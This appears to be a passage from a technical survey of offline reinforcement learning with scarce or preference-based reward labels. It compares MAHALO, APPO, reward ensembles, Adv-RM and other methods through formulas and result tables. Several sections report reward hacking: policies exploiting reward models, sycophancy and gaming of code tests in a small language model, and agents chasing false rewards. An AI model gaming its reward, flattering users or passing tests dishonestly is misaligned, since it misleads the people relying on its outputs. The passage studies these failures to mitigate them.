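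Label coverage had the same effect on the halfcheetah. With labels on a random 1% of the mixed data, the two methods scored almost the same. This fits the earlier calculation that, at the weights Li and colleagues used for locomotion, joint training hardly changes the reward where labels exist.

### Pessimism without joint training

Unlike the frozen reward, MAHALO's reward is pessimistic and adapts to the policy during training. Testing a pessimistic but frozen reward model would show which of these two differences matters.

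The closest test of this is UDS, the method that gives unlabelled transitions a reward of zero. Its rewards are pessimistic and never change. In imitation with actions it did well on some arm tasks:

| Task | Joint training | UDS | Frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 92.6 | 79.2 | 11.8 |
| Plate-slide | 80.4 | 76.2 | 34.4 |
| Handle-press | 71.4 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| Hopper | 104.1 | 32.2 | 97.9 |
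| Walker | 89.0 | 8.5 | 77.7 |

On push and plate-slide, most of the improvement over the frozen reward came without any adaptation. On the hopper and the walker, UDS did much worse than the frozen reward, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was too pessimistic. With labels on 1% of the data, its scores fell to about 1 on the hopper and 0 on the walker. Among similar states, the zeros then outnumber the real labels by 99 to 1, so a critic that averages over them shrinks differences in reward to about a hundredth of their true size.

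Results from a method called SMODICE support the same interpretation for the arm. SMODICE first trains a classifier to tell the expert's data from the rest, then uses the classifier's output as a fixed reward. The standard version often diverged on the arm tasks, but a variant with a different training loss did slightly better than MAHALO on arm imitation. A fixed reward can therefore be enough for arm imitation if it distinguishes expert behaviour from other behaviour. The same variant did much worse than MAHALO on locomotion.

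A less crude frozen reward would lower each prediction according to its uncertainty. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such a reward with an ordinary prediction on a three-by-three grid, where an agent has two steps to reach a corner. The 120 labelled transitions came from a near-optimal policy that sometimes acted at random, and the unlabelled ones from random exploration. The pessimistic reward did much better when the labelling policy rarely acted at random, so the labels covered few alternatives. Its advantage shrank as that policy acted at random more often.

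Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of the pessimistic reward method that was given an exact model of the environment. It did slightly better, but the difference soon disappeared as they added unlabelled data. This suggests that pessimism about the reward alone may be enough when transitions are plentiful and labels are scarce, though results from a nine-cell grid are weak evidence about robots.

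Li and colleagues discuss one method of this kind, Provable Data Sharing, but don't include it in their experiments. Researchers continue to build on it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) fits a conservative reward to the labelled transitions, fills in the missing rewards and then runs a pessimistic learner. Because these steps are separate, the error bound for the last one doesn't depend on which transitions have labels, so a developer can treat choosing which transitions to label as a separate problem.

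The form of pessimism also affected the results. Li and colleagues ran MAHALO with absolute pessimism on the locomotion tasks and describe its performance as similar, with slightly lower scores on the halfcheetah. The scores were close on the hopper and the walker, but lower in all five halfcheetah scenarios, including 28.6 against 68.3 with sampled rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that the lower scores come from PSPI, the underlying algorithm, which also scored below ATAC on halfcheetah data with every reward recorded.

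### What the experiments did not measure

Li and colleagues report how well the finished policies perform under the true reward. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares that with the return the reward model predicted, so the experiments don't show whether any policy exploited the frozen reward.

In the halfcheetah imitation tasks, the policy probably didn't exploit the frozen reward, because that reward was constant and favoured no behaviour over another. The frozen reward failed because it gave the policy no guidance. Joint training fixed this lack of guidance rather than reward exploitation.

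Push with expert rewards is a better candidate, since the frozen model had real rewards to learn from and the policy trained on it still had a low success rate. But the success rate would also be low if the model underestimated the reward for good pushes. Tracking predicted and true return during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiments also did not test biased labels. With real rewards, every label was the simulator's exact reward, so no labeller could favour the wrong behaviour.

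For each task and scenario, Li and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1,000 and reported the best result. They did this for the frozen reward too, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although MAHALO also had a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ to choose for each benchmark. A developer with only a fixed dataset couldn't tune this way, because they would have no true scores with which to pick the best setting. The standard errors don't include the uncertainty about which setting to pick.

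### A later independent test

In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) ran MAHALO on imitation from states and got much worse results. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, MAHALO matched the teacher at balancing a pendulum but scored 0.29 on the hopper, 0.17 on a four-legged robot and 0.04 on the halfcheetah. The paper lists 0.025 for a swimming robot, but its reported returns give 0.24. With either figure, MAHALO had the lowest average of the six methods tested.

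Gavenski and colleagues attribute this to MAHALO's reliance on additional data with particular characteristics. The theory partly supports that explanation. When the expert's actions are missing, MAHALO has to learn from its other transitions how to reproduce the expert's movements. If those transitions come from policies that never move like the expert, even a perfect reward model won't help. The comparison was also uneven, because Gavenski and colleagues' own method can train in the simulator, while MAHALO learns only from recorded data. Their results are evidence about how much MAHALO depends on its data, but they didn't test a frozen reward, so the results don't show how much of its performance comes from joint training.

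## How other adversarial and conservative methods differ

Several other methods train a reward function against a policy or lower its predictions as a precaution, but unlike MAHALO, they don't couple a reward model to a critic. They differ in what acts as the adversary, what limits it, and whether new labels are added during training.

| Method | Adversary | What limits it | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
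| MAHALO | Reward model and critic | Reward labels and recorded transitions | No |
| Adversarial imitation | Reward function | The class of reward functions | No |
| Reward ensembles | None; several fixed models score each output | – | No |
| Lower values for unfamiliar tokens | None; a fixed rule lowers the critic | – | No |
| Adversarial examples | A second policy | It must score well on the reward model under attack | Yes, usually automatic |
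| Models trained against policies | A policy | The class of policies | Yes, from the environment or from people |
| A gate on new experience | None | – | Yes, but the gate can reject them |

### Rewards that separate an expert from a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a game,

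$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \big[J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $J(\pi,f)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the reward function $f$. The reward function is the adversary. It changes to give the expert a high return and the learner a low one, and the learner then changes to close the gap.

The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016). It trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that look like the expert's. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the expert takes A 90% of the time while the learner takes it 50% of the time. With equal amounts of data from each, an ideal classifier puts the probability that an example came from the expert at $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 64\%$ for A and $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 17\%$ for B, so the learner shifts towards A. Once the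 learner also takes A 90% of the time, both probabilities are 50% and the reward no longer favours either action, so a new policy trained on that final reward would learn nothing from it.

This game is close to relative pessimism, because maximising $J(\pi_E,f) - J(\pi,f)$ over $f$ is the same as minimising $J(\pi,f) - J(\pi_E,f)$, the learner's improvement over the expert. The two differ in what limits $f$. Demonstrations carry no numerical labels, so the adversary can always choose a constant function, under which no policy improves on the expert. The learner therefore does best by matching the expert, as in ATAC when $\beta = 0$. MAHALO's labels can rule out the constant function if they vary between transitions, which allows the policy to improve on the data.

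Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs the learner to act in the environment. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, adapt it to fixed datasets that contain expert recordings and more varied, lower-quality ones. Their method learns a model of the environment, runs the policy inside that model, and fits a reward $r$ by minimising

$$Z\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb E_{\text{all data}}[b(s,a)\,r(s,a)],$$

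plus a regularising term. This lowers the reward on pairs that the policy visits in the learned model. It raises the reward on expert pairs, and on recorded pairs with a large weight $b(s,a)$. The factor $Z$ is one plus the average weight, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in this expression.

The weights determine which behaviour the policy imitates. If every weight is zero, the target is the expert's data alone. If every weight is one, the target is an equal mixture of the expert's data and the whole dataset. Larger weights keep the policy where the environment model is more accurate, but also make it copy worse behaviour. Yue and colleagues choose the weights to minimise an upper bound on the loss relative to the expert. Their method is conservative because it keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, whereas MAHALO is conservative because it searches for bad rewards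 that are still consistent with the numerical labels.

Wu and colleagues argue that pessimism belongs in the critic, not the reward. Their example is a tree in which every step goes left or right, the expert always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf carries a true reward. A tree of 20 steps has about a million leaves, and the learned reward may be wrong at any of them. Lowering the reward away from the expert's path doesn't reduce the search much, because an ordinary learner has to try a path to discover that its reward is low, whereas a pessimistic critic gives unfamiliar paths a low value from the start.

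They therefore use an offline learner, such as ATAC, to train the policy in each round. The policy then acts in the environment, and the reward function updates to separate the expert from the learners so far. Each round adds new behaviour but no reward labels. The reward stays fixed while the policy trains, so the critic, though pessimistic, can't push the reward down as MAHALO's critic does.

### Caution in the reward alone or the critic alone

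A reward ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compare three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose five models score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all five score a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2, only because of the 3.0. Its lowest score is 0.9, and its average minus half the variance is about 1.08, so both cautious rules rank the second response higher.

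Coste and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. They generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score from an ensemble of the small models. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a random quarter of the labels were wrong. With these wrong labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. When the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With wrong labels, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

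The lowest-score rule resembles worst-case planning over a version space, but it considers only the five reward functions in the ensemble. If all five overrate a response, so does the rule, even if another reward function fits the data equally well and gives the response a low score. MAHALO and pessimistic fine-tuning of a language model's reward model each search their whole class of reward functions for such a function. The ensemble rule also takes the minimum separately for each response, so it can combine low scores that no single reward function gives together.

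Provable Data Sharing (PDS) is similarly cautious in offline reinforcement learning with few reward labels. It predicts rewards for unlabelled transitions and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The critic of the offline learner that uses these rewards may also be pessimistic, but it does not affect them.

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) does the reverse. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, leave the reward model's scores alone and lower the critic. They treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and estimate how likely each token is to come next in the reward model's training data. Writing $\mu$ for this distribution, the critic's target is

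$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[Q(s',\pi)] & \text{if } \mu(a \mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible return. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so a practical version needs a cut-off instead of exactly zero.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable rewards by comparing responses from training with responses from the starting model. Their reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the response from training contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in under ordinary training, but they stayed rare under BSPO, and the gold score kept rising with all three sizes of reward model.

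The rule depends only on the data, so unlike MAHALO's critic it doesn't search for the values that make the current policy look worst. As a result, the rule doesn't change the critic values of a policy that uses only supported tokens, whereas an ensemble penalty can also lower the scores of familiar responses. But the rule also leaves any reward errors on familiar text in place. Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model has captured people's preferences well on such text, so their method offers no protection if the labels favoured flattery.

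### Searching for reward errors and correcting them

Instead of guarding against errors that might exist, a developer can search for actual ones and retrain the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second language model to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The attacking policy receives

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

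for a response $y$ to prompt $x$, provided $R_1$ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. In the experiments $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so a low score from $R_2$ counted for far more than an extra point from $R_1$. With equal weights, the attack's success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the attack had found a real error in 100% of the sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation.

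To repair a reward model, they pair each successful attack with an ordinary response and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on conventional ones. In tests with a gold reward model, however, their best performance was only slightly higher. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

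Adv-RM creates the new labels without human input, by assuming that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong one among the attacker's responses (−0.70). The assumption therefore seems sound for the extreme cases that Adv-RM uses, but Adv-RM misses errors that both models share. The attacker learns to avoid these errors because, with $\lambda = 10$, it gets a reward of 22 for a bad response that scores 2 on $R_1$ and −2 on $R_2$, but −18 for one that scores 2 on both.

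Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Adv-RM's tests did not include standard attacks such as small edits to the text. They use simpler corrections, such as penalising a reward model whenever inserting an unrelated sentence raises a response's score. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others, so they recommend combining several.

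*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector. A language model called the Hacker learns to score highly on the reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses, and the Hacker gets more reward when the Auditor misclassifies its responses as good. The Auditor's only input is the reward model's internal activations, not its score. The Auditor's examples of good responses come from the original preference data and are first checked against a measure of real task success.

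When the final policy trains, the Auditor's estimate $A$ that a response is genuine scales the reward $R$ to

$$R \cdot A^{k},$$

where $k$ sets the severity. In one test, genuine responses and exploits had nearly the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor gave them average estimates of 0.89 and 0.21. With $k = 2$, a response with the genuine averages keeps a reward of about 0.72, and one with the exploit averages keeps about 0.04. The formula assumes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

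These are the rates of two kinds of exploitation in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model:

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of a reward ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

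The Auditor's policy was nearly as helpful as the one trained on the ordinary reward (78.6 against 79.2). Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share.

The paper attributes the Auditor's advantage over retraining to continuous monitoring, and describes a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But both models are frozen while the final policy trains, and both score every response. The Auditor's access to internal activations may explain more of the difference. A policy trained for long enough might learn to evade a frozen Auditor too, though training the Auditor against the Hacker makes this harder.

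### What a new label adds

The earlier choice between two actions shows why a correction can improve the expected return when pessimism can't. A's reward is 0.5, and B's is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Any policy chosen without knowing B's reward therefore has an expected return of 0.5, whichever form of pessimism is used.

A single accurate label for B changes this. The policy can take B if its reward is above 0.5 and A otherwise, which raises the expected return to

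$$\int_0^1 \max(0.5,\,b)\,db = 0.625.$$

A new label rules out some of the reward functions that fit the old data, while a worst-case calculation only chooses among them. A correct new label can also reveal bias in the old data when every function that fits the old labels is wrong in the same direction.

An automatic label adds information only as far as its rule is right. If two reward models disagree about an unusual but excellent response, Adv-RM's rule would label it bad. The new examples also need variety. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. They suspect that the reward model overfitted to similar attacks.

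Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, develop a theory of this kind of search for learned models of the environment. Their objective is

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|,$$

where $V_\pi(M)$ is the policy's return in the real environment and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its return in the learned model. The policy is the adversary and looks for the largest error in either direction, while the model tries to be accurate. In RAMBO and ARMOR the roles are the other way round, because the model tries to make the policy's return look low.

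In practice, the method rewards a policy for visiting states where the model predicts badly, collects real transitions there and retrains the model. In five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with an ordinary fit. In one task, a pendulum, the average error over all regions rose. In another experiment, policies trained entirely inside the learned models came close to the best real performance on four tasks, while the usual data collection failed on three of them.

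Dann and colleagues propose the same loop for reward models but have not tested it. A policy trains on the current reward model, people correct its behaviour, and the reward model trains again with the corrections. The policy step in this version differs from their objective. A policy that maximises the predicted reward will find behaviour that the reward model overrates but miss excellent behaviour that it underrates, so nobody would see the underrated behaviour and correct its score. The loop also needs people who can judge new behaviour during training. Dann and colleagues call pessimistic methods passive by comparison, but no corrections are available with a fixed dataset.

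### A gate on new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the rewards received during training may be wrong. For example, a robot's faulty speed sensor may produce a large reward. MAHALO treats every recorded reward as correct and makes pessimistic estimates where rewards are missing. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) starts from experience known to be free of reward hacking and treats new rewards as suspect if they conflict with what it has learned.

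It uses a reward model and a value function, both fitted in the ordinary way. When a new transition has a reward far from the reward model's prediction, the learner does the following:

1. Make two temporary copies of itself.
2. Train one copy on the stored experience and the other on the same experience plus the new transition, for the same number of steps.
3. Estimate the return of both resulting policies with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
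4. Keep the new transition only if including it does not lower the estimated return.

In one test, an agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but pressing a certain tile gives a false reward of 5 and leads the agent to move the box down. The copy that trains on this reward learns to press the tile repeatedly. The current reward model has learned that moving the box down is bad, so this copy gets the lower score and the learner discards the transition.

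This method is a gate rather than an adversarial game, because no part of it is designed to lower the policy's score. The reward model gives its ordinary estimate, not the lowest one that fits the data, and the gate only determines whether a piece of experience is used for training. After the comparison, the reward model and value function resume training on the experience the gate has accepted.

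If the estimated return of each copy is within $\epsilon$ of its true return, the gate is guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10. If the reward model is off by at most 0.1, the value function is off by at most 1 and the environment is simulated exactly, then $\epsilon$ is at most 1, and the gate is certain to stop only losses greater than 2. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted transitions. MAHALO's guarantee instead compares the finished policy with the behaviour policy.

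In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. In most of these tests, the comparison used the real environment's dynamics. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the gate as without it.

Opryshko and colleagues also removed the gate and trained a policy on a permanently frozen reward model. In five of the seven tasks, this policy performed as well as one trained on the true rewards, so a good set of initial data was often enough. In one of the other tasks, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the policy's true performance fell sharply. In one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while the true return collapsed.

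The gate can't detect a flaw the reward model has already learned. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points by collecting the same boosts again and again instead of following the course. If the initial data lead the reward model to assign high reward to boosts, a policy that circles to collect them gets a high estimated return, so the gate lets the experience through.

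## Learning from preferences between trajectories

MAHALO needs numerical rewards for individual transitions. Many datasets record only which of two trajectories a judge preferred. These preferences constrain a trajectory's total reward but not the reward of each step. Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO) adapts the game between policy and follower to preference data, using a single function as both reward model and critic.

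### What comparisons leave open

For a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, $g(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards that a reward model $g$ assigns to the steps. The theory in this area mostly leaves out discounting, so $J$ here is the expected total reward. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, and Ren and Xie point out that it doesn't affect the choice of policy either.

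Uncertainty about the individual steps can affect that choice. Suppose a task has two steps, each with actions A and B, and the first action doesn't affect the second state. A is better than B by $x$ at the first step and by $y$ at the second. If the data contain only the trajectories "A then B" and "B then A", the comparisons can identify only $x-y$. When $x-y=0$, the best plan could be A twice ($x=y=1$) or B twice ($x=y=-1$). But each action makes up half the data at each step, so the usual coverage ratio for always taking A is only 2.

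*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that coverage of single steps is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Its guarantee relies on how well the data cover whole trajectories, which can be a far stronger requirement. If the data are collected by choosing between two actions with equal probability at each of 25 steps, a fixed sequence of actions has a coverage ratio of 2 at every step but $2^{25}$, about 34 million, over the whole trajectory.

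Step coverage can be enough if the data come from a single policy that looks only at the current state. In the two-step example, such a policy would also produce "A then A" and "B then B", and the comparisons would determine $x$ and $y$ separately. Ren and Xie prove a guarantee of this kind. They also show that observing only the total reward of each trajectory, instead of the reward at every step, multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about $H$. Comparisons have the same leading dependence on $H$ as total rewards.

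### The confidence-set solution

Zhan and colleagues apply worst-case planning over a version space to comparisons, in an algorithm called FREEHAND. It fits a reward model $\hat g$ by maximum likelihood, then keeps the set $\mathcal H$ of all reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well. The policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big[J_g(\pi)-J_g(\mu)\big],$$

where $J_g$ is the return under reward function $g$. This has the form of relative pessimism, but the reason for subtracting the behaviour policy's return is different. ATAC subtracts it to protect against a badly chosen weight. FREEHAND has to subtract something, because a reward function with every total shifted downwards would fit the comparisons equally well and predict any lower return.

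With $M$ comparisons, the loss relative to a well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to $\kappa/\sqrt M$. Here $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in total reward into a probability. It is about 150 if totals can differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. It grows because nearly every judge picks the better trajectory when the gap is large, so another comparison provides little information about the gap's size.

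FREEHAND is impractical with neural networks because, like other exact searches over a version space, it has to find the worst hypothesis for every candidate policy. If the environment's dynamics are unknown, it has to search a set of transition models at the same time. Zhan and colleagues call the planning step computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the limit on misfit with a penalty.

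### APPO's game and its penalty

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make that replacement. They set up a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward function follows:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\big[J_{g^\pi}(\pi)-J_{g^\pi}(\mu)\big],\qquad g^\pi\in\arg\min_{g}\big[J_g(\pi)-J_g(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(g;\hat g)\big].$$

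The penalty compares $g$ with the fitted model $\hat g$ on pairs of recorded trajectories:

$$\mathcal E(g;\hat g)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big\{g(\tau^0)-g(\tau^1)\big\}-\big\{\hat g(\tau^0)-\hat g(\tau^1)\big\}\Big|.$$

If one trajectory's total exceeds the other's by 2 under $\hat g$ and by 1.5 under $g$, the pair adds 0.5 to the average. Adding a constant to every total does not change the average. The penalty requires no labels beyond those used to fit $\hat g$, so it can use every recorded trajectory.

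A more obvious penalty would be how much worse $g$ fits the comparisons than $\hat g$ does. Kang and Oh reject it because adding this term directly omits the multiplier that a constraint on the likelihood would require, and the resulting game has no guarantee of sample-efficient learning.

The absolute difference avoids this problem as long as $\lambda$ is large enough. Suppose no trajectory is more than $C$ times as common under the best policy as in the data. Then replacing $\hat g$ with another reward function $g$ can lower the best policy's predicted improvement by at most $C\,\mathcal E(g;\hat g)$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $C$, the penalty is always larger than this reduction. A likelihood penalty is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so small errors add very little to it. With $C=4$ and a penalty of $100d^2$, an average error of $d=0.01$ adds only 0.01 to the penalty but can lower the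 best policy's predicted improvement by up to 0.04.

This argument counts more against a fixed weight than against the likelihood itself. Ren and Xie keep the reward model and critic separate, as in MAHALO, and use the plain likelihood loss for the comparisons. They obtain a guarantee with a suitable weight, but they assume completeness for every reward model, critic and policy.

### One function for the reward and the critic

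The game still requires the return of $\pi$ under every candidate reward function. Kang and Oh's first version, APPO-rollout, estimates this by running the current policy in the environment each round, which an offline learner can't do. The performance difference lemma offers a way around this:

$$J_g(\pi)-J_g(\mu)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\big[Q_g^\pi(s_h,\pi)-Q_g^\pi(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The states on the right all come from the data, but the formula needs the value function $Q_g^\pi$ for each $g$. Kang and Oh therefore start from a critic $f$ and calculate the reward of a step as its value minus the expected value of the next step. This is the implied reward from the analysis of MAHALO, without discounting:

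$$\hat r_f(s_h,a_h)=f(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb E\big[f(s_{h+1},\pi)\big],$$

with $f=0$ after the last step. Under the reward $\hat r_f$, the critic $f$ is exactly the value function of $\pi$. Substituting $f$ for $Q_g^\pi$ and $\hat r_f$ for $g$ turns the follower's problem into

$$\min_f\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal E(\hat r_f;\hat g).$$

MAHALO penalises the Bellman error between its separate $f$ and $g$, but APPO defines the reward in a way that makes that error zero. With only one step, as in much work on language models, the implied reward is just $f$.

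Two recorded trajectories of two steps each show how the penalty acts on the critic:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's value for the first recorded action | 5 | 4 |
| Critic's value for the policy's action in the second state | 4 | 2 |
| Critic's value for the second recorded action | 3 | 1 |
| Implied reward of the first step | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Implied reward of the second step | 3 | 1 |
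| Implied total | 4 | 3 |

The implied rewards put trajectory 1 ahead by 1. If $\hat g$ puts it ahead by 1.5, the pair has a mismatch of 0.5. Raising the 5 to 5.5 or lowering the 4 in the first column to 3.5 would remove the mismatch. If the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones, either change also makes the policy look worse than the data. Lowering trajectory 2's last value from 1 to 0.5 would remove the mismatch too, but it would make the policy look better, so the follower's objective favors the other two changes.

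### The algorithm and its guarantee

The full algorithm for unknown dynamics starts from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

1. Fit the reward model $\hat g$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and freeze it.
2. Fit a transition model to the recorded trajectories, to estimate the expected next value in $\hat r_f$.
3. Find the critic $f$ that minimises the follower's objective for the current policy.
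4. Shift the policy towards the actions that $f$ rates highly, using PSPI's exponential update.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $T$ rounds, and return an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

Write $C$ for the trajectory coverage ratio of the best policy $\pi^*$, $B$ for the largest possible return, $N$ for the number of recorded trajectory pairs and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions. Let $k_R$, $k_F$ and $k_P$ measure the sizes of the reward, critic and transition classes. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, Kang and Oh prove that with high probability

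$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathcal O\!\left(C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H k_R}{M}}+BH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT k_F,\,k_P\}}{N}}+BH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}\right).$$

The three error terms come from having too few comparisons, too few recorded trajectories and too few rounds, respectively. Halving the first takes four times as many comparisons, and halving the third takes four times as many rounds. More rounds also increase the second term, because each policy depends on all the earlier critics, so the estimates must be accurate for more possible policies. Halving the total error can therefore take 16 times as many recorded trajectories.

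The theorem assumes that the reward and transition classes contain the true reward and transitions, and that the critic class contains the value function of every policy under every reward function in the reward class. It doesn't require completeness. The data must cover the trajectories of the best policy, and $\lambda$ must be somewhat larger than $C$. Developers don't know $C$, so in practice they have to tune $\lambda$.

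As with MAHALO, the comparison with the behaviour policy needs no coverage of other policies. The true value function $Q^\pi$ implies the true reward $R$, so its only penalty comes from errors in $\hat g$. With unlimited data, the follower's minimum is therefore at most

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(R;\hat g).$$

If $\hat g$ correctly predicts the differences between recorded trajectories, the last term is zero and the policy maximises a lower bound on its true improvement for any $\lambda\ge 0$. Biased labels make $\hat g$ mispredict those differences, and a larger $\lambda$ then weakens the guarantee.

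### Results on robot-arm tasks

In their experiments, Kang and Oh drop the transition model and use the recorded next state. They also train a separate network to estimate the value of that state, so the implied reward only approximately satisfies its definition. The frozen $\hat g$ is an ensemble of three small networks.

The experiments with APPO used eight Meta-World tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons between 25-step segments. The simulator's true reward supplied the labels, and two segments counted as a tie if their rewards differed by no more than 12.5. The data came from agents that succeeded about half the time. On these datasets, policies trained on random or constant rewards fail, so a good score requires useful reward information. On MAHALO's hopper and walker tasks, by contrast, even a constant reward worked well.

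The strongest baseline uses the same kind of frozen reward model with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that trains its critic only on recorded actions. The success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | APPO, 500 | Frozen reward, 500 | APPO, 1,000 | Frozen reward, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 53.5 | 10.1 | 59.0 | 8.5 |
| Press button behind a wall | 64.3 | 0.3 | 63.0 | 0.5 |
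| Turn dial | 81.0 | 61.4 | 81.4 | 69.4 |
| Close box | 18.2 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Open drawer | 87.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Pull lever | 75.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| Sweep | 26.8 | 87.0 | 17.4 | 87.5 |
| Sweep into a hole | 24.1 | 28.4 | 18.2 | 26.0 |

APPO's average success rate was 55.0%, compared with 50.0% for the frozen reward, and each method had the higher score in eight of the 16 comparisons. APPO's lead came entirely from the two button tasks. On the other six, the frozen reward averaged 65.0% and APPO 53.4%.

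APPO had a slightly better average rank than the frozen-reward method (2.1 against 2.3) and clearly better ranks than three other methods. One used a Transformer as its reward model, one learned a value function directly from preferences, and one trained the policy without a reward model. In a separate test with smaller label sets, 100 comparisons were enough for APPO to outperform a policy trained on the true rewards. APPO learned with a wide range of $\lambda$ values, although tuning $\lambda$ improved its performance and stability.

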